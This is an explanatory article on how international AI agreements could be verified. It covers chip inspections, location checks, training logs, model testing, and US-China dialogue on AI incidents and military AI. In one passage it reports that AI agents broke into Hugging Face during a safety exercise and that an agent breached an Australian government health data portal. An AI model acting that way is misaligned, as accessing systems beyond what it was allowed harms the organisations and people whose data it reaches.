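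The simple way to pursue the first goal is for inspectors to visit data centres, count the chips, look for signs of tampering and put up cameras, as American and Russian inspectors once counted missiles at each other's bases. MIRI thinks this could start almost immediately with current technology if countries agree to the visits. In a more advanced version, the chip helps to confirm its own location by replying to messages from several servers, which time the replies. If a reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the message was sent, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away, because nothing travels faster than light. This method needs no visits, but it needs chips whose identity is secure against a well-equipped state, and current chips were not built for that.

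For the second goal, MIRI suggests keeping logs and re-running samples of the logged work, much like the method above. It also suggests limiting the speed of connections between groups of chips, because large-scale training needs very fast connections. Another possibility is to design a new kind of chip that can answer queries but can't train models. Companies already sell chips specialised for answering queries, but a determined government might still manage to train models on them.

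The third goal is in the worst state, for reasons that have little to do with treaties. A verifier could require proof that the model under test is the same one the developer trained or deployed, so that nobody can substitute a weaker one. But MIRI says that, as of 2026, capabilities are still advancing faster than evaluators' ability to test them. The verifier could therefore be certain which model was tested, even though the test measures its capabilities poorly.

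Visits involve an old trade-off, since whatever helps an inspector catch cheating may also help a spy. But what governments will accept can change quickly. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as shocks that led to deep and fairly fast cooperation, in the first case even between the United States and the Soviet Union. After a similar shock involving AI, governments would have to use whatever verification methods already existed, which is a good reason to develop unobtrusive ones early.

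An Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), reaches a similar view. One scheme it describes would install narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres and run the confidential checks in a separate data centre that both sides have verified. The report argues that research and changes in state policy could soon reduce costs and security concerns enough to allow agreements that governments would refuse today. By contrast, it predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons.

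On 24 November 2026, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by researchers from China and the West (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The paper draws on past cooperation and examines how to turn broad goals into checkable claims. It describes three complementary approaches, which are oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Inspections and interviews would presumably belong to the first, sealed records to the second, and special chips and sensors to the third. Shih and colleagues say that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research and testing, with officials and companies involved. They also want the two sides to research verification in a way that both can trust. This may matter as much as any particular device, because a government is unlikely to rely on a sensor that only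 its rival has been able to take apart.

### Where AI is easier than carbon

AI verification has some advantages over emissions accounting. An emissions inventory has to cover millions of cars, boilers and cows, whereas only a small number of companies train models near the frontier, and a verifier could identify all of them. Chips, unlike tonnes of coal, can also be tracked individually. A manufacturer can give each chip a serial number and record its buyer, so an auditor can tell exactly which chip is missing.

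The chip supply chain is also narrow. TSMC dominates chip manufacturing, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the most advanced lithography machines that chip factories use. A rule on chip production would therefore reach most of the world's advanced AI through a handful of firms, whereas regulating carbon at its source would require governments to deal with every coal mine and oil field.

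A verifier can also check computation by repeating it, as long as someone has kept the records. A trusted cluster can rerun an hour of training from months ago and get nearly the same numbers, whereas no one can burn the same tonne of coal again to check the original reading. This is probably the greatest advantage AI verification has over emissions accounting.

The chip bottleneck may not last either. In November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip it can buy under American licences, because it was trying to build its own supply, though he thought it was probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. As Chinese factories catch up, foreign trade records will cover less of China's stock of chips.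 Inspectors would then depend more on China's own production figures. American export controls may speed this up, because they keep the best chips out of China for now but also give it a reason to make its own.

Even a good count becomes less useful as algorithms improve, because developers need less compute to reach the same capability. Baker and colleagues think it probably isn't possible to keep a fixed level of capability out of everyone's reach forever. They would use verification mainly at the frontier, so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. If defenders needed more time, governments could also limit chip manufacture, though the drawbacks would be considerable.

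### What governments have agreed

The United States and China have begun talks on AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* traces them to the May 2026 summit in Beijing and predicts that doubts about access and verification will make them fragile. When President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on AI, which President Trump prefers to call "super intelligence." Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House promised a meeting by November.

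*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two sides. Both describe a dialogue for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and a separate channel for communicating about AI incidents. The quoted passages give neither side a right to inspect anything, ask for records or test a model.

An incident channel could still be valuable. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid, the US government would want a quick way to convince the Chinese government that the breach wasn't an attack. This is no longer far-fetched. VOA, the American state broadcaster, mentions that nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise in 2026, and that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health data portal.

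But the two governments have to decide what to report. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether an "incident" includes a stolen model or a market crash, and who will be at each end of the line. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules that make large AI companies report serious incidents, then a shared threshold for telling the other side. So the international channel depends on domestic reporting, just as a national inventory depends on energy statistics that the country already collects. It also depends on each government's willingness to pass on bad news, since silence might mean either that nothing has happened or that somebody chose not to report it.

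Before the next meeting, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange could matter most in the long run. Countries could compare their emissions only once they had common methods, and the IPCC published its first inventory guidelines in 1995, almost thirty years before the first reports under the Paris Agreement. A test that American and Chinese experts both accept would be a first step towards common methods for AI, but AI governance would have to move much faster than climate diplomacy did.

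Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without one. The Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), reports that Xi called more broadly for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The next day Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what they would contain or when negotiations would begin.

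None of this provides for verification. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the military pledge. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former American security official, said that September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

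The pledge on military decisions is also a strange place to begin if the aim is a commitment each side can check. It concerns who gives an order inside a command system, which chip counts and training records don't show. An inspector would need to see some of a government's most secret procedures. A declaration of how many AI chips each country owns would be far easier to check, and Baker and colleagues consider ownership much less sensitive than use. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union once told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were.
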